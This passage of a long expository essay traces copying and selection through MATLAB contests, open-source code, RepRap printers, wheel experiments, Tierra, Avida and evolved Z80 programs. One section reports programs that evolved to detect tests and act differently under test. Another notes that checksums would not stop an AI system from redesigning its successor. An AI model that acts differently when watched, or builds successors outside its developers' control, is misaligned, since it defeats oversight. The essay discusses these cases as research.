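| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Relative number among all entries | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Relative number among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
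| Average gain when an entry took the lead (standardised score) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Earlier entries that a successful entry drew on directly | 2 | 3 |

These ratios imply that a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap gained eleven times as much as a successful tweak. Leaps produced only one in 17 new leaders, yet they accounted for roughly two fifths of the total improvement from both kinds of change. Most leaps finished well behind the leader, though other contestants could ignore failed attempts. If we count all failures as zero, the average attempted leap may even have added more than the average attempted tweak. That estimate leaves out the time needed to write a new program and depends heavily on a few very large jumps.

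Successful leaps also drew directly on slightly more earlier entries than successful tweaks did, so they were less original than the word "leap" suggests. Miu and colleagues think that the people who wrote them often put old code to a new use.

Because most people copied the leader, the entries became more alike. Miu and colleagues divided each contest into successive groups of entries and counted the distinct lines in each group. In their statistical model, this measure of diversity fell by about 14% with each additional tenth of the entries, which compounds to a fall of roughly three quarters over a whole contest.

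This could leave a contest stuck with a mediocre approach. A new idea usually starts unpolished and has to compete with a program that many people have already refined, so contestants may drop it before anyone learns how good it could become. Miu and colleagues compare this to the "Concorde fallacy" of continuing with a project because of the effort already spent on it. Old entries stayed available, however, which is a safeguard that most living populations lack. In a 2009 contest called Colour Bridge, contestants abandoned one approach for another and later returned to the first.

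Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) looked at individual contestants in a follow-up study of the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*. They found that most of the progress came from "pragmatists", who copied, innovated and took risks as the situation required. Pure innovators and habitual copiers contributed less. Prestige also played a key role in the spread of information, so people probably didn't choose whose code to use by the published score alone.

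### When a family tree becomes a network

A family tree gives each text or program a single parent, which suited nearly all the chain letters but not most of the MATLAB entries. Miu and colleagues traced each line of an entry to the most recent earlier entry that contained it, and found that the average entry drew on about three others. When they traced each line to the entry that introduced it, the average rose to 49.

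Both numbers can be right because borrowing compounds. If each program combines two or three earlier ones, which were made the same way, the number of ancestors can pass 49 within four to six rounds. The average entry that took the lead contained code from 19 different people, although its author needed to look at only a few programs.

In a tree, exactly one path connects any two programs. Suppose program C takes most of its lines from A and a sorting routine from B. If A and B share an ancestor, two routes lead from that ancestor to C, forming a loop. A method that draws only trees must leave out one parent, probably B, and the sorting routine then appears to have originated in C. A network can show both links and how much was copied through each. *Networks of lexical borrowing and lateral gene transfer* recommends networks for human languages for the same reason, since people take words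 from neighbouring languages as well as from their parents. Separating selection from transmission among such programs would require Borgstede's extended Price equation, which allows for degrees of parenthood.

Programming languages have mixed in this way for decades. Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, reconstructed their history and found that designers had widely exchanged features between branches. New languages typically combined improved components of several older ones, and appeared in bursts when new technologies or new communities of users created a demand for them. The contests followed a similar pattern over days, with large jumps in the score separated by quieter periods in which tweaks continued to improve the leading program.

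The evidence of copying is weaker for programming languages than for the contests. Languages have no accepted "cultural genome" to compare, as Valverde and Solé explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*. They used Wikipedia's information on which languages influenced which, and picked out the main lines of influence with a similarity measure like the one behind Amazon's recommendations. We can't tell from this information how much of an earlier language a later one kept. Designers also borrow ideas, which they have to rebuild in their own language, and Sperber's doubts about copying apply much better to that than to pasted code.

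A programming language's success may also depend less on its quality than it seems to. In *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (2015), Valverde and Solé reproduced the statistical pattern of adoption and decline with a simple model in which programmers decide whether to take up languages that other programmers already use. Quality plays no part in the model, much as in the one that accounted for the popularity of most Facebook messages.

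Researchers can follow the code itself in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) looked for the first project to record each version of a file, then for every later project that recorded an identical one. This method finds only exact copies of whole files. It misses cases where a programmer copies one function or edits a file before saving it, so the true amount of copying must be higher.

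Programmers can also reuse code without copying it, by calling a package that someone else maintains. When the maintainer fixes a bug, everyone who uses the package can get the fix by updating. A copied file, however, starts its own lineage. Its new owners may change it, and nobody has to tell them about faults found in the original. Security flaws can therefore survive in copies, even in popular, active projects.

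Such a flaw spreads, though nobody wants it, because people copy the useful file that contains it. The 374 developers who answered a survey by Jahanshahi and colleagues were generally unconcerned about bugs in the code they reused. A useful file can also spread for reasons that have little to do with its contents. Programmers were more likely to copy files from popular projects, presumably because more of them saw those files, though at least half of the files they copied came from small and medium-sized projects. The number of times a file has been copied therefore doesn't by itself show how good it is.

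### Random changes to working programs

People made all the changes described so far with a goal in mind. One way to test how much their judgement matters is to change programs at random. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) did this to 22 programs, ranging from four short sorting routines to widely used tools such as the text-search program grep.

The researchers used software that copied a randomly chosen piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces, but never wrote new code. In one set of trials the pieces were statements in the language C, and in another they were the much smaller instructions that the computer runs after translating the C. The researchers changed only code that the program's tests ran, since changes to other code would have been harmless only because the tests never ran it. They made at least 200 altered versions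 of each program with each kind of change, then ran the tests.

On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. There are many ways to write a program that does a given job, so changing the code does not necessarily break it. One common sorting method, for example, splits a list in two and sorts each part separately. Swapping the two instructions that sort the parts changes the order of the work but not the result.

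Poor tests could produce the same finding, since a broken program passes if nobody checks the part that broke. The share of harmless changes was 26.7% for the sorting routines, whose tests exercised every instruction, and 29.8% for a group of benchmark programs with thousands of tests. It was 43.7% for production software, whose tests covered on average only 38% of the statements. Schulte and colleagues regard these differences as small, but the differences look large enough to suggest that weak tests inflate the overall average. Weak tests can't explain the result for the sorting routines, however. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 altered versions of one routine by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work.

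Whether a change is harmless depends on how the program is judged. A version that does unnecessary work passes a test of correctness, but in a MATLAB contest it could have lost points for being slow.

Harmless changes also raise the error threshold. In Eigen's formula, every error spoils the copy, but if 36.8% of errors do no damage, the harmful error rate is only $0.632u$. At one error per thousand symbols, a version with a twofold advantage could then be about 1,100 symbols long instead of 690. This calculation is only illustrative, because Schulte and colleagues altered statements and instructions, not single symbols. Also, people copy ordinary programs, whereas a random change to a program that copies itself can destroy its ability to copy.

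Harmful changes would soon accumulate if nobody removed them. For one of the sorting routines, 26% of single changes to the compiled code were harmless. If the effects of successive changes were independent, only about one version in 800 would still work after five changes. Schulte and colleagues tested the program after each change and discarded the failures, which gave them 100 working versions that were each 250 changes away from the original.

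Those distant versions also tolerated further changes better than the original did. Some of this came from useless instructions, which can change without harm, but tolerance still rose slightly when the researchers kept the program from growing. Nobody had selected for tolerance directly, so this was another case of "survival of the flattest".

### What the programmers contributed

Random changes rarely make a program better. In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each program that passed the existing tests. They then checked whether any of these versions happened to work correctly where the planted bugs had caused failures. Together, these versions repaired 12 of the 55 bugs, usually by changing some other part of the program so that the bug no longer mattered. Only 207 of the 55,000 versions repaired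 anything, or about one random change in 700 if we also count the altered versions that failed the existing tests.

The MATLAB contestants beat the leader with about one entry in 17. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and theirs was probably harder, since a leading contest entry lacks the obvious room for improvement that a planted bug leaves. But the gap gives a rough idea of how much it helps to understand the code. Some of that advantage may come from selection, because contestants could try several changes on their own computers and submit the best, and only that change would appear in the contest records. The same is true when a language model writes a change and tests it before anyone sees it.

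Skill alone doesn't explain the improvement in the contests, however, because 94% of entries failed to beat the leader. If contestants had chosen at random which earlier entries to copy, they would have built on failures as readily as on successes. In the Price equation's terms, selection must have contributed a large positive amount, since people strongly preferred to copy the leader. The average change during copying may well have been negative, because most tweaks made little difference and most leaps made things worse. The published figures are not enough to calculate either amount, but they fit a process in which programmers' changes were far better than random though still mostly unsuccessful, and selection made each success the starting point for everyone else.

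Schulte and colleagues suggest that software tolerates random changes because programmers have spent decades keeping code that survived other people's edits and accidents, not because anyone designed it to be tolerant. They call this natural selection, while acknowledging that human engineers do the copying, changing and choosing. Where engineers deliberately choose which code to keep, the process is closer to breeder selection, although they would have bred for tolerance unintentionally.

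The experiment with 250 successive changes makes the idea plausible, because tolerance increased there without a designer. But short sorting routines also tolerate many changes, and Schulte and colleagues themselves give the simplest explanation, which is that any task can be programmed correctly in many ways. That explanation would apply even to a new program. A fairer test would compare old, heavily revised programs with new ones that do the same job and are checked with the same tests. If selection is responsible, the old programs should tolerate more random changes.

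## Instructions for building machines

A computer can copy a program quickly, but somebody has to build each copy of a machine. RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a 3D printer that prints many of the parts needed for another printer. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at Bath University, invented it, and the project began in 2004. The printer follows a digital file, melting a plastic filament and laying it down in thin layers. Anyone may download the plans, change them and share the result.

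### About half of a printer

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the printer makes 48% of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Including these fasteners, which make up 73% of all the parts, lowers the share to 13%. People supply the fasteners, steel rods, belts, motors, electronics and a nozzle, and assemble and adjust the machine. Counting parts probably overstates the printer's contribution, because a plastic bracket counts the same as a motor.

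The 48% figure came from Edward Sells, a member of the team. In his thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), he expected that a redesign could soon raise the share to 67%. New tool heads for printing resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible polymer might raise it to 94%, but the machine would not be able to make motors and some of the electronics until much later. The RepRap website later gave the share as 70%.

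Bowyer didn't consider it a defect that the RepRap printer needed people to assemble its copies, because nearly all living things depend on other species. Clover, for example, can't reproduce without bees. Machines can make accurate parts continuously but are bad at assembling them, which people find easy. People who helped the printer reproduce would get useful objects from it, as bees get nectar from clover. The first people to buy a complete set of parts from another RepRap owner paid with a case of beer.

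The Bath team completed the first copy in May 2008. The parent, a model called Darwin, had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the new machine made for itself in about 20 minutes. Jones and colleagues found that the copy worked as well as its parent. They also argue that quality need not decline over generations, because builders adjust each new machine with callipers or similar instruments. A copy also doesn't inherit its parent's wear, because the shapes of its parts come from digital files. The process follows von Neumann's scheme but relies on people and the internet for much of the work.

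### A family of designs

A machine inherits nothing from the printer that makes its parts. If a Darwin prints the parts for a Mendel, the model that followed it, the result is a Mendel. So we have to trace the ancestry of designs rather than of individual machines.

The designs had already branched by 2010. The main line ran from Darwin to Mendel, which included many improvements that users had suggested online. Two companies sold machines derived from RepRap but made from laser-cut parts. Bits From Bytes, in Britain, sold one almost identical to Darwin in size and capability, and MakerBot, in the United States, sold a smaller one. A father and son cut their version from wood. Cornell University's Fab@Home printer may not count as a descendant, since its designers took inspiration from RepRap but developed it independently. Mendel combined ideas from many contributors, so even the main line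 is closer to a network than to a tree, as with the MATLAB programs.

Most of the changes that Jones and colleagues describe were deliberate attempts to solve a problem. The first mechanism for feeding in the filament used four pairs of wheels, because the original plastic was slippery. Vik Olliver, another member of the team, replaced the wheels with a threaded rod. The rod gripped much better, but later versions of the mechanism relied on a flexible drive that tended to break after about 50 hours. When the team switched to a harder plastic called ABS, wheels gripped well enough, and the Mendel design used them again.

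Large ABS parts curled up as they cooled. The team tried printing inside a roasting bag filled with hot air from a hair dryer, which worked, but the bag kept getting tangled in the machine. Meanwhile Olliver was testing polylactic acid (PLA), a plastic made from plants, for environmental reasons, and PLA turned out to hardly curl. The change to PLA was therefore intentional, but the reduced curling, one of its main benefits, was accidental.

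### Printers that don't print printers

Jones and colleagues write that they intended RepRap to evolve by artificial selection, "as the Labrador has evolved from the wolf". Its users did the selecting, and they had their own reasons for wanting a printer. The figures for two RepRap models, Darwin and Mendel, show what improved.

| | Darwin | Mendel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of materials | €500 | €350 |
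| Weight | 14 kg | 7 kg |
| Largest printable volume | 3.0 litres | 5.6 litres |
| Self-made parts, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |

Mendel was cheaper and lighter than Darwin and could print larger objects, but it could not make a larger share of its own parts. Some users raised that share to 57% by replacing the metal bearings with plain bearings. The metal bearings made the standard design sturdier but reduced the share it could make.

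RepRap enthusiasts called the laser-cut printers "RepStraps", meaning machines that can print parts for a RepRap but can't make a significant fraction of their own parts. A RepStrap can therefore have RepRaps as offspring but not other RepStraps.

Jones and colleagues estimate that the population of both kinds grew from four machines at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, which means it doubled about every three months. They couldn't tell how many were RepStraps. Printing one set of parts takes about 58 hours at Mendel's normal speed, so the supply of other parts, and of people willing to assemble them, must have limited growth much more than printing time did.

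Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of RepRap owners were printing other printers by then, and that a mass-produced descendant cost much less than a home-made copy. It is an opinion piece and gives no count of machines by design, so we can't say exactly how much of the ability to self-copy survived in the most popular printers. But that ability would decline, because once a factory makes the copies, a printer's ability to print its own parts no longer affects how many copies there are. If printable parts also cost more or work less well than laser-cut ones, the covariance in the Price equation is negative, and selection removes them.

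Similarly, seedless grapes can't reproduce by seed, but growers have spread them widely from cuttings because people prefer to eat them. Bowyer wanted a printer that its owners could copy for their friends, but most buyers presumably wanted a cheap printer that worked. Jones and colleagues predicted that even a poor reproducer would improve by Darwinian selection if people could copy it freely. That's right only if "improve" means becoming better at whatever gets it copied. A feature that buyers don't care about, including a safety feature, will last only if somebody else insists on it or it comes with something buyers want.

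### Improving a wheel without understanding it

RepRap's contributors were mostly engineers and hobbyists who knew a good deal about what they were changing. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device they don't understand. Participants adjusted a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track by placing a weight in any of 12 positions on each of its four spokes. A wheel is easier to set spinning if its weights are near the axle, but an off-centre arrangement can give it a faster start.

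Derex and colleagues arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain inherited the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students tried to pick the faster wheel in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, where the maximum was about 154. Scores on the test of understanding barely changed, from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors that matter. Students who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they mostly tried wheels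 that fitted the theory.

Derex and colleagues concluded that technology can improve when people keep small gains, even if no one understands why it works. The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues doubted this in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Their main objection concerns the test, which also let students answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, though that answer was always wrong. Someone who guessed among all three options would score 3.3 on average, and someone who guessed only between the two wheels would score 5. The actual averages lie between these figures, so it is hard to know what they measured.

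Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that left out this option, and added a control group with no experience of the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with speed. The finding undermines the claim that understanding stayed flat, but it doesn't prove that understanding made the wheels faster, because students later in a chain inherited better wheels and could have learned from them.

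A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports no correlation between test scores and wheel speed. But the team also graded the theories that participants wrote, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The team argues that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pictures of wheels, when they had practised building them. The theories improved over the first four generations and got worse in the fifth, perhaps because the last participants knew that nobody would read theirs.

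Participants in the original experiment did not make changes at random either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin points out that they avoided arrangements that reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part, but one of them, Robert Boyd, still thinks the evidence on balance favours cultural transmission.

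People may also rebuild a good solution from incomplete information. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* by giving participants only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels still improved, and different solutions gradually became more alike. This convergence is close to what we would expect from Sperber's attractors, although the attractor here was a better wheel.

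In an experiment with a different task, reported in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that chains of participants could develop and keep wasteful solutions that did nothing, because those solutions were appealing to the mind.

I would not put much weight on the wheel as a model of harder engineering problems.

There are only 20,736 possible arrangements, and each chain made 25 attempts. The best of 25 random attempts would on average beat about 96% of the arrangements, so trial and error can do well on a problem this small. A printer has far more parts that affect one another, and its builders depend more on good guesses about what to try. Even so, the wheels got faster in all four experiments, and the first one showed that people can make substantial progress with a partial or mistaken theory, as long as they can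 measure the result and keep what works.

### Machines designed not to evolve

RepRap's founders wanted their design to evolve. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, argued that designers could prevent self-copying machines from evolving. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argued the same. Designers could make each machine check its instructions for errors, or encode the instructions so that any alteration makes them useless. They could also keep the instructions out of the machines and broadcast them from a central computer.

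Jones and colleagues point out that nothing can copy information forever without error, and that errors drive Darwinian evolution. But to prevent evolution, a designer only has to make errors so rare that none is likely to get through in all the copies that will ever exist.

Suppose a machine's instructions are a million symbols long and one symbol in a thousand is wrong in each stored copy. If the machine stores three copies and follows the majority at each position, two copies will be wrong at the same position about three times in a million. That still leaves up to about three errors per set of instructions, on average. With five copies, the average falls to at most about one error per hundred sets.

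The machine can catch most of the remaining errors with a check number, which it calculates from the instructions and compares with a stored value. If the check number has $k$ binary digits, a random alteration has a chance of $2^{-k}$ of passing. Among $N$ copies, of which a share $p$ contain an error, the expected number of altered copies that pass is

$$N\,p\,2^{-k}$$

If a trillion copies were made and one in a hundred had errors, a 32-bit check number would let about two altered copies through. With 64 bits, the chance that even one would get through is less than one in a billion.

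A designer can add a second barrier by scrambling the instructions so that decoding any part correctly depends on the whole text. One wrong symbol then turns everything into nonsense, and the machine can't build a working copy. Altered versions still arise, but they leave no descendants, so selection can't accumulate changes. Ordinary instructions, by contrast, often tolerate changes. More than a third of the random changes that Schulte and colleagues made to programs left them still passing every test.

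These calculations assume that the checking equipment works. If it fails in one machine in a million, about 10,000 of the trillion copies would receive altered instructions unchecked. Most of those lines would soon end, because the fault is in the parent's equipment and not in its instructions. The offspring would normally have a working checker, which would reject the altered text. A line could continue only if the alteration also disabled the checker and left everything else usable, which scrambling makes extremely unlikely. But this would have to happen only once, because that machine's descendants could then accumulate further changes.

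Broadcasting avoids this problem, since the machines have no stored instructions to pass on. A mistake in reception may spoil one copy, but the next copy gets a fresh transmission. The operator can also stop the copying by switching off the transmitter. But a mistake in the central instructions reaches every machine at once.

Deliberate redesign is much harder to prevent. Anyone who can rewrite the instructions can usually calculate a new check number or encode the new version correctly. A digital signature offers more protection because the machine accepts only instructions approved with a secret key. But a person with the complete plans can build a machine that doesn't check signatures, much as the father and son built a RepRap out of wood.

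Under broadcasting, evolution can also move from the machines to the central library of designs. If several companies broadcast competing designs, based each new design on an earlier one and made more of whatever sold, the designs would vary, inherit features and spread at different rates, even if no machine ever made a copying error. Error checks also would not stop an AI system from redesigning its successor. To prevent that, its developers would have to control which designs it could build and deny it access to the signing key.

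## Programs that copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to make self-copying programs that could evolve, which Drexler, Freitas and Merkle wanted to prevent in self-copying machines. Ordinary computers are badly suited to Ray's aim because they copy files almost perfectly, so errors rarely supply variation. Ray also thought that a random change to machine code, the instructions that a processor runs directly, would nearly always break it. In 1989 he therefore designed Tierra, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one.

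In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) describes how he made Tierra's machine language tolerant of random changes. It has 32 instructions, one for every possible pattern of five bits, so a random change always produces a valid instruction. To jump to another piece of code, a program searches the surrounding memory for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address. The processor skips any instruction it can't carry out.

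### An ancestor of 80 instructions

Ray wrote the first program by hand while debugging the system, and it could do nothing except copy itself. The program finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves that much memory. A copying routine then fills the memory one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own simulated processor, and the parent starts on the next copy. The program's 80 instructions serve as both its description and its working parts, which von Neumann's machine kept separate.

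Ray had to build errors into Tierra. It flipped a random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it ran, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. At those rates, between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contained a copying error. Tierra also made some calculations come out slightly wrong, which could indirectly spoil a copy.

The memory typically held 60,000 instructions, and the ancestor's descendants soon filled it with about 375 programs. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, starting with the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. Another routine, the slicer, gave each program a turn on the processor. Ray didn't choose which programs survived, but his rules influenced what kind did. If all turns were equally long, short programs had an advantage because they needed fewer turns to copy themselves.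 Ray could remove this advantage by making turns proportional to length.

### Parasites and shorter programs

In Tierra, a single flipped bit could turn the pattern that marked the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. A program with this change measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But programs could run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring found and used a neighbour's copying routine.

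Ray called such programs parasites. They were short and copied themselves quickly while there were enough complete programs nearby. When those became scarce, the parasites couldn't find a copying routine, and the reaper deleted them. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do. A parasite's fitness therefore depended on how many complete programs were around it.

79-instruction programs that resisted the parasite later appeared, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got around their resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove out all other programs. Their shorter descendants could copy themselves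 only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction "cheaters" then exploited this cooperation.

Parasites could also keep a population diverse. Ray switched off mutation and started a population with programs of 20 different lengths. Only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions, but when he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths remained. In other runs, parasites copied so inaccurately that they mixed pieces of different programs, which kept evolution going even with mutation switched off.

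Where the rules favoured short programs, self-sufficient ones also became more efficient. The shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. In other runs, the programs got no shorter than 27 or 30 instructions. Programs improved fastest when mutation affected one in four of them per generation. When it affected half or all of them, the population often died out, as expected from the error threshold.

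### How Avida's programs learned to compare numbers

Tierra's programs competed only at copying. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system called Avida in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Avida's programs could also get extra processor time by performing calculations.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how random changes and selection can produce a complicated ability. The experiment started with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but not calculate. Programs were rewarded for performing any of nine logical functions, each of which operates on one or two strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they agree. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, NAND, and a program has to use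 it at least five times to perform EQU.

Performing a function that needs at least $n$ NANDs multiplied a program's speed by $2^n$. Each of the simplest functions doubled its speed, and EQU made it 32 times as fast. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. Lenski and colleagues set the rewards, as a breeder might, but let the programs compete on their own.

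EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers traced one lineage in detail, counting a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

One of the harmful changes, step 110, came just before EQU appeared. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU but removed another function, AND, which had multiplied the program's speed by four. Ignoring any effect on copying efficiency, the two steps together made the program four times as fast (32 for gaining EQU, divided by 2 for losing NAND and by 4 for losing AND). When the researchers reversed step 110, EQU disappeared, so the harmful change had been necessary for that program to perform EQU.

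The first program with EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them removed its ability to perform EQU. Simpler functions depended on 22 of those 35, so EQU had largely reused code that selection already favoured. In all 23 populations, the parent of the first program with EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions, and typically seven.

None of those functions was essential by itself. Lenski and colleagues withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions in each of 36 environments. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when they rewarded every function, and chance could explain the difference. But they found that complex functions evolved only if selection also favoured simpler ones. The shortest known program for EQU has 19 instructions, and there are about 8 × 10²⁶ possible programs of that length. Many longer programs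 would also work, but a population rewarded only for EQU would have to find one mostly by luck.

### Copying that starts by chance

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written, self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their main language had ten instructions, and nearly all other byte values did nothing. In each round, the researchers paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. A running program could change itself and its partner. The programs had no task, and no rule rewarded copying.

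Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The copying code can be very short, because a loop that copies one byte and moves to the next can eventually copy the whole program. One published example writes its copy backwards, which works because the program reads the same in both directions.

Whether self-copiers arose depended on the programming language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write by hand in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte self-copier, but none arose there either. When the researchers added a hand-written self-copier in either language, its copies often took over.

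Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Runs without random mutation produced self-copiers about as often as runs with it. Self-copiers had taken over only three of 1,000 populations after 128 rounds, so they could rarely have been present from the start.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the first study, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. The original method detected self-copiers only after they had taken over, so the team built a test that identifies them individually. They then measured how many programs they had to check, on average, before finding the first self-copier.

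| How the programs arose | Programs checked before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random programs modified one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs wrote | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Letting programs interact was a better way to find self-copiers than generating completely random bytes, but a worse way than generating random bytes in better proportions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards chance, because the researchers knew which bytes were instructions. Still, it shows that interaction isn't an especially good way to find self-copiers. They do need interaction to spread, since a self-copier can't overwrite other programs unless it runs alongside them. So chance can produce the first self-copier, but selection can't favour it until it has other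 programs to replace.

### Copying and problem-solving in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs and rewarded programs for solving problems. Each program was 32 bytes of machine code for a real processor, the Z80. The researchers divided the programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials required loops.

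The researchers tested each program on three numbers. If it got them all right in an average of $k$ steps, it had a probability of

$$1-0.3\,\frac{k}{512}$$

of running alongside another program. If it failed, the probability was 0.3. A program that took 100 steps to pass therefore ran about 94% of the time. Passing the test only gave a program more opportunities, and it still had to copy itself. Programs that solved their task but couldn't copy themselves eventually got overwritten.

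The first self-copiers to spread used a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Later self-copiers used the LDIR instruction, which copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for copying, tolerated mutations better and could use the remaining space for calculation.

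Programs with LDIR also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. These programs reliably replaced the first kind when there were tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The tasks therefore affected how programs copied themselves.

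In a minority of runs, the penalty for using many steps led programs to evolve a way to detect tests. During a test, the processor held the input number in a particular place, which contained zero when two programs ran together. These programs checked that place and stopped early only during tests, which improved their scores without interrupting their copying. This was harmless here, since the programs still had to give correct answers, but it shows that selection can produce programs that behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

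As in Avida, solving easier problems helped with solving harder ones. Completely separate groups solved only the simplest polynomials. Groups did much better when the partner came from the whole population in 5% of pairings, because a solution to one task could become the starting point for another. Rewarding nearly correct answers didn't have the same benefit.

Programs didn't need to copy themselves to become good at the tasks. When the researchers had the system copy programs exactly, which left all 32 bytes available for calculation, the programs solved more of the harder tasks. Programs that had to do their own copying reached the same solutions by a wider variety of routes.

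### A language model writes the changes

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, replaced random mutation with a language model. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated memory and the last one still running wins. A program can win by overwriting its opponents' instructions so that they crash. It can also copy itself to many places in memory, which makes it harder to eliminate.

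The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, a short manual and an existing program, and asked it to make changes that might improve the program. The model didn't see the results of any battles. A separate search program ran the battles and kept the best program of each type, with types defined by how much memory a program used and how many processes it started. The search did worse when it kept only one program overall.

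Without selection, programs that the model wrote from scratch beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written programs on average. Kumar and colleagues then ran a 1,000-step search against each human program in turn. Between them, the resulting programs could beat or draw with 283 of the 294. But a typical evolved program beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human programs, because it was specialised in beating one opponent.

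In a second experiment, each new champion had to compete against all the earlier ones, so the target changed every round. Biologists call this a Red Queen process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Later champions did better against programs written by humans that they had never faced. Across 96 separate runs, the champions' behaviour also became more alike, although their code didn't. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers averaged many runs.

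The variation here is guided, because the language model knows something about programming and tries to improve what it changes. It can't tell which changes will work, so much still depends on selection. Running the same search with random changes would show how much the model's knowledge contributes. Kumar and colleagues expect the contribution to be large, because most random changes produce programs that don't work.

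Even with the model, Core War programs don't do the copying that their evolution depends on. A program may copy itself thousands of times during a battle, but those copies disappear when the battle ends. The search program selects which version to keep and passes it back to the model. This is close to the MATLAB contests, with a language model in place of the contestants and breeder selection based on battle results.

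### Why computer viruses depend on their authors

Computer viruses copy themselves outside the laboratory, often very widely. But Ray wrote that viruses, worms and Core War programs can replicate but can't evolve, and *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) repeats the claim. Lenski and colleagues made the more cautious claim that viruses need direct intervention to mutate and evolve.

One reason is that ordinary computers copy files so accurately that viruses get very few of the random changes Ray had to add to Tierra. Most of the changes that do occur probably do nothing useful, and one that damages the copying code leaves the virus with no descendants. Ray's claim that nearly every change to machine code is fatal seems too strong given Schulte and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments didn't flip bits, and harmless changes aren't necessarily useful.

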